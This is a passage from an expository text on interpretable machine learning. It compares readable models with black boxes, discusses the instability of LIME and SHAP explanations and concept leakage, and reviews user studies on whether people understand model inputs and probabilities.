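The restriction did not reduce average performance on yes-or-no outcomes. Random forests did about four points better on numeric outcomes, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −4 to 11. Peterson and colleagues also ran an ordinary lasso and report that the two readable methods together performed best on 57.5% of the yes-or-no data sets. That figure is probably too high, because it may count some data sets twice. The winning shares of all six methods add up to 168%, so there were many ties.

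Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. In one data set, the outcome depends on whether an even number of five particular switches are on. The sparsity-ranked lasso scored 50%, no better than guessing, while the neural network scored 99%. The lasso failed because its formula could not represent that kind of rule, even though the rule fits in one sentence and people can easily read it.

In a data set on sleep apnoea, the readable method had an R² of 38%, compared with 96% for the random forest. By default, the software had deleted every product of inputs before training because those products rarely varied. When Peterson and colleagues changed that setting, the readable method's R² rose to 91% in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The default setting therefore accounted for most of the original gap between the two methods.

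The comparison has other limits. Peterson and colleagues were testing their own method, did little tuning on any of the models, and used only data sets with at most 50 inputs and fewer than 10,000 rows. They acknowledge that black boxes may do better with more data, so a credit bureau with millions of records can't rely on these figures.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods on 216 data sets. Their results show how much performance depends on which readable method is used. On numeric outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine came first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Linear models came near the bottom. On yes-or-no outcomes, the Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight lead, Naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study included no black boxes, so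 its results can't show how readable models compare with them.

Comparing a neural network only with a linear model therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by fitting straight lines. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) thinks that Breiman made a similar mistake. His simple models were linear models and trees from CART, a 1984 program that picks one split at a time without searching for the best whole tree. Modern programs do search for it, but they take longer to run. In Billa and colleagues' tests, one such program took about a hundred times as long as ordinary tree training and produced much smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy.

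Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for generalized additive models (GAMs). Rudin uses older evidence from lending. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that a readable scorecard had done slightly better on test data than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

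### When the lender's customers change

Most of these tests use records from the same source as the training data, which may make flexible models look better than they are. Suppose a flexible model learns that one group of borrowers has a risk 10 percentage points higher than a linear model predicts. If a recession then changes how people borrow and the gap falls to 4 points, the flexible model is off by 6 points and the linear model by 4. The flexible model would be closer only if more than half of the original gap had remained.

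Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the linear part of the relationship and the mix of inputs stay the same, the linear model predicts better when less than half of the nonlinear pattern carries over. If the nonlinear pattern is stable, the flexible model keeps its advantage.

Billa and colleagues tested a different kind of change. They left a quarter of the range of numeric outcomes out of training, then tested the models on that quarter. The Explainable Boosting Machine and the other leading methods kept their rankings, so allowing curves did not generally make readable models fragile. But the test changed only which outcomes appeared, and a recession might also change the relationship between inputs and outcomes. A lender can come closer to testing for that by training on older loans and testing on newer ones.

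### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

In Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Breiman borrowed the title for the common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a given class for which

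error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where θ is a small margin and the errors come from the training data. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of old borrowers and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in the class that belong to the set.

Noise in the outcomes brings models closer together. Suppose that chance flips each recorded outcome with probability ρ, so that some reliable borrowers default after an accident and some risky ones repay after a windfall. A model that was wrong on a fraction e of borrowers is now wrong on e + ρ(1 − 2e) of them. Here is what happens to a complex model with 5% errors and a simple one with 10%:

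| Chance of a flip | Complex model's error | Simple model's error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 3 |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | 1 |

With a margin of three points, the simple model is outside the Rashomon set when there is no noise and inside it when chance flips 20% of outcomes. Neither model can predict the flips, so the complex model loses part of its advantage even though the simple model has not improved.

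Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add an argument about how people train models. It has four steps:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors. For the simple model above, 20% flips raise it from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. The error measured on the training data then becomes a less reliable guide to the error on new cases. With 400 borrowers, a measured error rate would typically be off by 2.2 percentage points instead of 1.5.
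3. An analyst who tests the model on held-out records notices the problem and moves to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are close to the best, so the analyst has a better chance of finding one that is simpler still.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument on real data. When they added noise to four data sets, the decision trees that did best in cross-validation were shallower. Across 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio was higher for shallower trees and for linear models with fewer inputs. When they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets, the number of good trees of a fixed depth rose, on average, with the noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that the analyst has to simplify even if a complex process produced the data, because a complex model would fit both the process and the noise.

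A large Rashomon set could still consist entirely of complicated models. To rule this out, Semenova, Rudin and Parr assume that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that similar models have similar errors. They imagine a class of 100,000 complex models in which 1% are good. If the simple models were chosen at random from this class, 526 of them would be enough to guarantee good performance with 99% probability. If only 0.1% were good, it would take 5,156. They admit that nobody would choose simple models at random.

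The argument therefore works only when outcomes are noisy and simple models can approximate the complex ones. It also depends on the amount of data. The extra uncertainty from noise shrinks as records accumulate, so a lender with enough records could learn subtle patterns that a lender with fewer would have to give up. Semenova and colleagues also say that their link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, and that it may not hold when the method of scoring errors lets a single extreme case dominate.

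Billa and colleagues' results add no support to the argument. The relative performance of most readable methods on numeric outcomes barely varied with their indicator of noise. This is a weak test, though, because they included no black boxes, and because their indicator, the error from predicting each case from its nearest neighbour, also rises when the true relationship changes sharply between similar cases.

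Even if a simple and accurate model exists, finding it can take a lot of computing. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)* suggests first running several standard methods, such as boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set of similarly accurate models is probably large and the search is worthwhile. These models may still disagree about individual applicants, so an applicant's result could change when a lender retrains its model.

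### Images and text

Rudin thinks researchers misunderstood the Occam dilemma because many of them worked on problems with almost no noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a network keeps improving as it learns finer detail. Whether a borrower will default depends partly on luck, so extra detail stops helping far sooner.

She puts language in the same category as vision, which is harder to accept. Many sentences could continue with any of several words, so the next word is random given the text so far. That makes predicting it a noisy problem by her own definition, yet large networks dominate it. The other condition is probably the better explanation, since no known class of simple models comes close to a large network at predicting words, however noisy the task is.

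A short formula is of little use for images if its inputs are pixels, which mean nothing on their own. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports that some image networks designed to compare a new image with known examples were as accurate as unrestricted ones. People can look at the examples and judge whether the comparison makes sense. But the network still computes similarity with a great many parameters, which are no easier to follow than those of an unrestricted network.

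For tabular data with noisy outcomes, a developer should expect a readable model to do about as well as a black box until tests show otherwise. For photographs and free text, the developer will usually have to use a black box and decide whether to add an explanation.

### Explaining one prediction with LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a popular method for explaining single predictions. It works on any model that will answer queries. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a black box, which gives a 60% risk of default for an applicant with three missed payments and six months in the job. If someone changes the application, the black box gives these risks:

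| | Six months in the job | Ten years in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Three missed payments | 60% | 22% |
| No missed payments | 20% | 12% |

A simplified version of LIME explains the 60% as follows:

1. Make many copies of the application. In each copy, randomly keep the three missed payments or replace them with none, and keep the six months or replace them with ten years.
2. Get the black box's risk for each copy.
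3. Give copies that are closer to the real application more weight, for example 1 for an unchanged copy, ½ for one change and ¼ for two.
4. Fit a small linear model to these risks, with one number for the missed payments and one for the short time in the job.

With a very large number of copies, the missed payments get 30 percentage points and the short time in the job gets 28. The lender can then tell the applicant that both mattered and that the missed payments mattered slightly more.

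### How LIME's own sampling changes the answer

With only twelve copies, the result depends on which ones happen to come up. Here are two possible runs for the same applicant and the same black box:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with nothing changed | 2 | 2 |
| Copies that keep only the missed payments | 4 | 2 |
| Copies that keep only the short time in the job | 2 | 4 |
| Copies with both changed | 4 | 4 |
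| Points for the missed payments | 25 | 30 |
| Points for the short time in the job | 28 | 23 |

After run A, the lender would give the short time in the job as the main reason, and after run B, the missed payments. The black box is deterministic and gave the same four risks both times.

More copies reduce the problem. With 100 copies, about one run in seven would still put the two reasons in the wrong order, and with 1,000 copies, fewer than one run in a thousand would. But a real model may have fifty inputs instead of two, and every copy requires another query, which can be slow for a large network.

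An auditor can measure this variation by running LIME perhaps twenty times on the same model and applicant, with a different seed each time. The standard deviation of each number in the explanation shows how much it varies. To compare the main reasons given in two runs, the auditor can list the top five inputs from each and divide the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. A vendor who reuses one stored seed will get the same explanation every time, but this hides the variation without reducing it.

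LIME's numbers vary here because the two inputs interact, so removing either one lowers the risk far more when the other is present. If their effects simply added up, a linear model would fit all four risks exactly, and any run with enough different copies would give the same numbers. LIME is therefore most stable for models that people could read without it. If LIME were fitted to the lottery's decisions instead of the stated probabilities, the lottery's draws would add more variation.

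Someone still has to choose how to weight the copies, however many there are. If every copy counts equally, the missed payments get 25 points. If a copy's weight is divided by ten for each change made to it, they get 37. Both numbers are correct, because they describe the black box's average behaviour over different sets of applications. But an applicant who sees only one of them can't tell that someone chose the weights.

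### SHAP and the order of the inputs

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a prediction among the input values using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. It starts from a baseline, adds the applicant's real values one at a time, and averages each value's effect over every possible order.

The baseline is the applicant with no missed payments and ten years in the job, whose risk is 12%. Adding the missed payments first raises the risk by 10 points, to 22%, and adding the short time in the job raises it by another 38, to 60%. In the opposite order, the short time in the job adds 8 points and the missed payments add 40. Averaged over the two orders, the missed payments add 25 points and the short time in the job adds 23. These sum to 48 points, the difference between 12% and 60%. SHAP usually uses the average prediction across a data set as its baseline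 instead.

This calculation involves no random draws. But twenty inputs give more than a million combinations of real and baseline values, so software often samples the combinations, which reintroduces chance, or takes shortcuts. Leblanc describes how TreeSHAP, a fast version for models made of trees, can assign a contribution to an input that has no influence on the model's predictions.

Even an exact SHAP value can mislead. An applicant who hears that missed payments added 25 percentage points to the risk will probably conclude that it would have been 35% without them, but the black box would have predicted 20%.

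### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model it explains. If it were, it would equal the model, and "one would not need the original model in the first place" (quoted in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*). An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere, and the person relying on it usually doesn't know where.

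This shows that explanations are incomplete, but they can still be useful, as maps are. People can check a map against the streets, however. Leblanc points out that they can check an explanation of a black box only against other explanations, and that the party providing it may have an interest in what it shows. For example, a lender could choose the weights for LIME that make its refusals look most reasonable.

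People can also be satisfied by an explanation that has little to do with what a model learned. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. Leblanc reproduces a comparison of two networks for recognising handwritten digits, whose saliency maps looked similar even though one network had trained on random labels and so had learned nothing useful. Leblanc also repeats an analogy from Rudin and her colleagues, in which an estate agent says that a house's price depends on the roof and the back yard, but doesn't say how.

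Rudin also sees practical benefits in readable models. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that included typed trouble tickets and details of cables dating from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which power engineers could read. Their comments helped her team find faults in the data and redefine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. An explanation of a black box could have hidden the same faults by leaving out the model's odd behavior.

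Her conclusion depends heavily on the accuracy comparisons. If a readable model predicts as well as the black box, it is a better choice than the black box with even a very good explanation. But if the black box would save lives that no readable model could, someone has to weigh those lives against the risk of trusting a wrong explanation.

### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations can help doctors even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest x-rays. Radiologists with a black box and saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those with the black box alone, and were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

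Hatherley and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Yin, who found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. This is evidence of a limited but real understanding of the model. A doctor who can anticipate the system's output can better decide how much weight to give it. They add that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, so an explanation doesn't have to be completely true to be useful.

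Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, explanations made people rely more on the system when they shouldn't have, or made people and system together perform worse than they did without any explanation. Hatherley and colleagues suggest remedies such as making users record their own judgement before they see the system's. They also recommend telling doctors who built the system, how the developers tried to avoid bias, and where it tends to fail.

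Rudin asks whether to use a readable model instead of an explained black box. Senoner and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared an explained black box with an unexplained one. For chest x-rays, there may be no readable model of similar accuracy, and in that case the experiment is a good reason to add the maps. But it doesn't give a hospital a reason to pass over a GAM when predicting readmission from a table of test results.

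Better performance also does not prove that the maps were faithful. A map might help by drawing a radiologist's attention to a suspicious area, whether or not the network relied on that area. This is fine if the aim is to find more lesions, but not enough if the hospital wants to check whether the network is using something irrelevant, such as a mark left by a particular x-ray machine.

### Relying on a tested record

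A third option is to put less weight on explanations and more on the system's record. This is a form of reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Computational reliabilism applies this view to computer programs, so a doctor may be justified in accepting a result from a black box if there is good evidence that the program is reliable. Hatherley and colleagues take a similar view of part of the problem. Citing Durán and Jongsma, they say information about a system's reliability can help users justify accepting or overriding its output, even if nobody has examined how it works internally.

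Checking predictions against many outcomes suits systems that involve chance. One borrower either defaults or doesn't, so a single outcome can't show whether a predicted risk of 31% was right. But if a lender's system gives 1,000 borrowers a risk of 31%, and their defaults are independent, between about 280 and 340 of them should default. 450 defaults would show that something is wrong, however convincing the explanation for each prediction.

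Random decisions can even improve the lender's record. The lottery gives loans to some risky applicants with a known probability, so the lender can correct for the ones it refused. If the lottery accepts applicants with a 75% risk one time in four, the lender counts each loan to such an applicant four times.

A good track record can hide a dangerous error. The neural networks in the pneumonia project performed best on past patients, even though they had presumably learned the misleading asthma pattern. More testing on similar patient data would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had all been treated under the existing system of care. But a doctor could see the problem in a readable rule.

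Reliability is also hard to establish for rare cases. If a system makes no serious mistakes on 300 patients with an unusual condition, its true rate of serious mistakes could still plausibly be as high as 1%. A system's record may go out of date when a hospital buys new equipment or a lender enters a new market. So anyone who claims that a system is reliable should specify for whom, under what conditions and how recently someone checked.

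Finally, a refused applicant can't learn what counted against them from a model's record of accuracy. A lender could show that its risk estimates are accurate to within a percentage point for every large group of borrowers and still be unable to explain a refusal to someone whose file contains another person's missed payments.

### The comparison with human judgement

Defenders of black boxes often reply that people are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues say that experts' explanations often don't match the reasoning behind their judgements, and that human explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence. They see no reason to hold post hoc explanations of black boxes to a higher standard, since we rely on experts anyway.

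The comparison does show that opacity alone can't disqualify a system. Before hiring a radiologist, a hospital looks at her training, exams and past work, not her neurons. This is much closer to checking a record than to reading a model.

But people and programs fail in different ways. If one network reads scans in a hundred hospitals, a mistake it has learned can recur in all of them. A hundred radiologists are less likely to all make the same mistake, and a colleague may notice an error. A radiologist can also say that a scan looks unlike anything she has seen before, while a network may return a confident answer unless its developers have built it to detect such cases. And a hospital can hold her responsible if she gives a false account of her reasons.

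Programs are much easier to test than people. An auditor can submit a loan application a thousand times, changing one detail each time and holding the noise variable fixed so that chance doesn't affect the comparison. Nobody can do this with a loan officer, who would remember the application and might judge it differently later in the day. If we apply the same standard to both, we should therefore expect much more extensive testing of the program.

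The comparison with people matters most when a black box would replace or assist human judgement and no readable model is good enough. It matters little for a lender that already has a readable formula as accurate as the black box. The loan officer's opacity is a reason to use the formula, but not to prefer the black box over it.

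## Testing whether practitioners and users understand the variables

A lender that keeps its readable formula has a model that people can follow in principle. Its loan officers may still fail to follow it, and often the inputs are to blame. Suppose an officer's screen shows this version of the loan model:

z = −1.2 + 0.8 × DLQ12 − 0.3 × x7

This version is no longer decomposable. The officer can still do the sums, but unless she knows what DLQ12 and x7 stand for, she can't explain a refusal to an applicant or notice that a number looks wrong.

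### What people need from an input

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes how users in child welfare struggled to understand a model's inputs. The researchers spent a year with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, using a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear model with more than 400 inputs, all chosen by people and written in ordinary language. Even so, most of the confusion and distrust came from the inputs, and little from the model or the type of explanation. Screeners were confused by wording such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One expert couldn't see why missing dates of birth for two parents would lower a child's risk.

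Zytek and colleagues think "interpretable" is too vague a word for an input, and replace it with several properties. The loan examples here are invented:

| Property | What it requires | An input that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Users know the words and codes | DLQ12 |
| Human-worded | The phrasing is what users would naturally say | "Has a job: FALSE" instead of "unemployed" |
| Understandable | It refers to something real that users can reason about | The logarithm of months in the job |
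| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it bears on the outcome | The weekday on which the application arrived |
| Trackable | Users can trace the value back to the raw data | A guessed value that looks like a recorded one |
| Simulatable | Users could recompute the value from the raw data | "Payment trend", with no formula |

"Simulatable" here applies to a single input, whereas Lipton applied it to a whole model.

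The input for missing dates of birth was understandable but not meaningful, and better wording would not have helped. Someone had to find out why the pattern was in the records or drop the input.

Researchers rarely test whether users understand the variables. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 defined the term, even briefly, and only one measured interpretability directly by testing people.

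### Rewriting x7

Suppose x7 is 3.89 for one applicant. The lender's developers took the number of months in the current job, added 1 and took the natural logarithm, because early months seemed to matter more than later ones. If an applicant left the box blank, the software filled in 48 months, the typical value. An officer needs four changes before she can use the number:

1. Undo the logarithm: exp(3.89) − 1 is 48 months.
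2. Convert to the unit people use, which gives 4 years.
3. Replace the code with a name: "Time in current job: 4 years".
4. Check where the value came from and mark it if it is a guess: "Time in current job: 4 years (left blank, typical value used)".

The last change may matter most. Zytek and colleagues found that people who monitored satellites were confused when a display mixed real readings with filled-in ones. The researchers also complain that common software libraries convert data into the form a model needs but have no functions for converting it back.

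Rewriting the input in years is not enough, because the −0.3 still applies to the logarithm. The first year in the job lowers the score by 0.77, but the fifth lowers it by only 0.07. An officer who sees "4 years" beside "−0.3" would assume that every year counts the same, so she also needs a short table or a curve showing the effect of each year, like those of a generalized additive model (GAM).

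Simplifying variables can hide the reasons for a score. Zytek and colleagues suggest adding up related counts, such as referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse, so that screeners have less to read. But if the model gives the three counts different weights, two children with the same total can get different scores, and a screener who sees only the total won't know why. The total is fine for a quick overview, but anyone checking a score needs the separate counts.

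### Predicting named concepts first

Undoing the logarithm in x7 gives an ordinary quantity, but pixels can't be converted back to one in this way. A concept bottleneck model addresses this problem by splitting a neural network in two. The first part turns an image into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", and the second predicts the species of bird from those scores alone. Training requires examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the species.

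*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that users can also correct the concepts. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an x-ray can set that concept to "present", and the second part of the network updates its prediction. These corrections also test the model. If accuracy does not improve when people supply the right concepts, the second part is probably not using the concepts as their names suggest.

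Suppose the lender trains such a network on bank statements. The first part scores each borrower from 0 to 1 for "irregular income", and the second part predicts default. Here are the results for 1,000 past borrowers, whose statements a person has also read and labelled:

| Person's label | Network's score | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 0.99 | 250 | 150 |
| Irregular income | 0.91 | 250 | 50 |
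| Steady income | 0.05 | 500 | 50 |

The network recognises the concept perfectly, since every score rounds to the right answer. But borrowers who score 0.99 default three times as often as those who score 0.91, perhaps because the network has learned to give the higher score to people with irregular incomes who also gamble. A loan officer would take the higher score to mean that the network is slightly surer.

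Concept leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name does not reveal. It can happen because developers often train the part that scores concepts together with the part that makes the final prediction, so the concept scores adjust to whatever improves that prediction. A score with decimals has room for this extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that if there is leakage, people cannot read the score simply as the probability that the concept is present.

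Researchers define leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. There is leakage about the outcome if

I(score; outcome) > I(true concept; outcome)

In the example, the score contains 0.15 bits of information about default, while the person's label contains only 0.09. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when the score for irregular income contains more information about another concept, such as homeownership, than the true label does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) provides a separate measure for each kind of leakage.

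### A test for leakage

An auditor can look for leakage without estimating mutual information:

1. Ask people to label the concepts in cases that the developers did not use for training.
2. Take only cases with the same label and compare the outcomes of those with high and low scores. Among the 500 borrowers with irregular incomes, 60% of the high scorers defaulted and 20% of the low scorers. If the score carried nothing beyond its name, both rates would be about 40%.
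3. Shuffle the scores within that group a thousand times and count how often chance alone produces a gap as large.
4. Repeat this for every concept, and again with each of the other concepts in place of the outcome.
5. Replace every score with a plain yes or no, retrain the second part of the network and see whether accuracy falls.

In the example, the last step lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%, because the network can no longer pick out the 250 borrowers who are more likely than not to default. This fall in accuracy doesn't prove leakage, because rounding 0.55 and 0.95 to the same "yes" also discards real uncertainty about whether the concept is present. Some developers use yes-or-no concepts from the start, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard concept bottleneck.

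The auditor can't tell from a gap in the second step what has leaked. Very irregular incomes may be both easier to recognise and riskier, in which case the score partly measures how irregular the income is. That is much less worrying than a hidden measure of gambling, and the auditor would have to read some of the bank statements to find out which of the two the score was measuring.

### Whether some leakage is acceptable

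Most researchers in this area want to remove leakage. They argue that it makes models harder to interpret and makes corrections unpredictable. If an officer overwrites a score of 0.99, for example, she may also unknowingly erase the hidden information about gambling.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody labelled scales, unless it gets that information some other way. In tests on photographs of birds, using fewer concepts harmed models that limit leakage more than other models. A model without leakage also can't fully explain its predictions if important concepts are missing.

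This is a good defence of leakage as a way to keep accuracy, but it is weaker when a refused applicant is told "irregular income" and gambling decided the outcome. One existing design adds unnamed values alongside the named concepts and lets the second part of the model use both. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as another route for leakage, but it seems preferable for anyone who has to give reasons. If the named scores pass the test above, the lender can at least see how much of a prediction comes from the unnamed values.

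### Clear models and overlooked mistakes

People may not use a readable model well even when every input is familiar. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

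In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve more. For each of the twelve, people who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs, even though copying the model would have given them better estimates on average.

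The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to that price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was, and that people found the model's high price more reasonable because they had just guessed it. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the clear model no longer did worse than the others. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with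 the clear model again did worse when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

A visible formula helps someone who is looking for faults in a model, but it may distract someone who is working through many cases. This distinction can reconcile these results with the pneumonia project, where people examined a readable rule before any hospital used it and found a danger that was hidden in the neural networks. The participants in the experiments were pricing one apartment after another and had to notice that an input was strange. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen the strange apartments by reading the coefficients and seeing that extra bathrooms would make the model's predictions wrong.

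The participants were laypeople using one simple model, and an experienced credit officer might notice more. Still, the lender shouldn't assume that showing officers the formula will help them catch its mistakes. The evidence is stronger for asking officers for their own estimate first, or for marking unusual applications.

### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Technical training does not solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested people who work with machine learning. They interviewed six data scientists about common faults, then planted six such faults in a dataset and in the questions about it. Eleven others explored the data with either GAM plots or SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs.

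The researchers planted one of the faults in the age column. For 10% of the people with high incomes, they replaced the real age with 38, the average, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything wrong. One participant saw the jump, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly.

The participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. The participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

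Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those given GAM plots answered factual questions about the charts more accurately than those given SHAP plots, and found the work less demanding. This result favours readable models over black boxes with added explanations, but some of the study's researchers had built the GAM software, and the two tools described different models.

Some of the 197 participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important input appeared as the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few voiced suspicion, and they were about as willing as the others to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

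### Willingness to use a model

Businesses often hope that showing people how a model works will overcome algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they predict better than people. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. About half saw the plots of a GAM, while the rest knew only that a model existed and what its average error was.

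Of the 180 participants who had to choose between using the model and relying on themselves, 63.9% of those who had seen the plots chose the model, as did 60.2% of those who hadn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Letting people change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles made a much bigger difference, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

People who had seen the plots made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles compared with 116 for those who hadn't, but the difference could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting such a small effect reliably would take 1,289 participants. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that plots don't greatly reduce aversion, but it can't rule out a small effect.

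More detail can also disappoint people once they have tried it. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a system that judged how positive or negative a text was. One version showed only a meter with the overall score, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on that score. The 100 users in the first of two experiments expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and undermined the simple ideas they had formed about how the system worked.

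Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with a simple display and revealing details gradually. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. But Springer and Whittaker's simple display helps users partly by hiding possible errors, so it would be a poor choice for a loan officer whose job includes finding them.

### Understanding a probability

An officer may know what every input means and still misread the output. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but also wrongly flags 9% of those who don't. It is tempting to think that someone with a positive result is 90% likely to be ill. Counting people gives a very different answer:

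| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Negative test | 1 | 901 | 902 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 98 people with positive results are ill, or about 9%. The percentages and the counts contain the same information, but with percentages the reader has to remember that 90% is a share of the ill and 9% a share of the healthy, while the table shows the two groups separately.

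An examiner can check whether someone has understood this, and not just memorised the answer, by changing the numbers. If 100 of the 1,000 people are ill, 90 of them test positive, as do 81 healthy people, so the chance that a positive result is right rises to 53% even though the test is the same. Similarly, if fraud became more common, the cases flagged by a lender's fraud detector would be more likely to be fraudulent.

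The lender also needs to say what the 31% means, because an applicant who hears only the number can't tell whether it is their risk of default or their chance of being refused in the lottery.

The 31% is also uncertain. If it rests on only 100 similar borrowers, of whom 31 defaulted, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. Stating that range is a form of transparency that doesn't require following the formula. People seem to want this kind of information. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), a survey about generative AI, found that labels showing how certain a system is were among the features people most often wanted and couldn't find.

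People may want a statement of uncertainty without understanding it. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which showing a prediction's confidence improved people's opinion of a system, but that better opinion can be mistaken. Kaur and colleagues cite Miller, who reviewed social science research and concluded that probabilities and statistical generalisations are usually unhelpful in explanations. Developers of stochastic systems can't avoid probabilities altogether, so they have even more reason to test their wording.

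### Different people, different displays

Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 people who use generative AI, 94 who build it or products based on it, and 56 who make or advise on policy. Participants rated the importance of thirteen transparency features, such as sources, plain-language explanations and independent audits, and said whether the tools they used had them. For each feature, the researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said the feature was available.

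The average gap was about 35 points for users, 22 or 23 for policymakers and under 20 for builders. All three groups rated the features as about equally important, so the gaps differed almost entirely because the groups disagreed about what was available. Only 28% of users said that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

Part of the reason may be that companies publish things most users never see. Only 29% of users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its risks, compared with 73% of builders. The gaps for some features are also less certain than they look. For example, the calculation for independent audits leaves out the 121 of 400 participants who didn't know whether audits were available.

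People also want different features for different tasks. When users imagined a low-stakes question, 12% counted limits on what the system should be used for among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when the question concerned their health.

The survey had no separate groups for auditors or for experts such as doctors. Zytek and colleagues' projects provide more evidence about experts, who often preferred the raw data to the model's inputs. Security analysts wanted the network logs behind a warning, and surgeons wanted a patient's heart-rate trace, not just the average. Lucic and colleagues add that one calculation can serve several audiences. An ordinary user might need only a ranking of the most important inputs, while an engineer might need a plot for each input with a value for every case, and both can be made from the same SHAP values.

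For the lender, this means showing the same fact in several ways. Here is how it might present x7 for the applicant who left the box blank:

| Audience | What they need to find out | What to show them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the code and the input work properly | x7 = 3.89, with its definition and its effect on accuracy |
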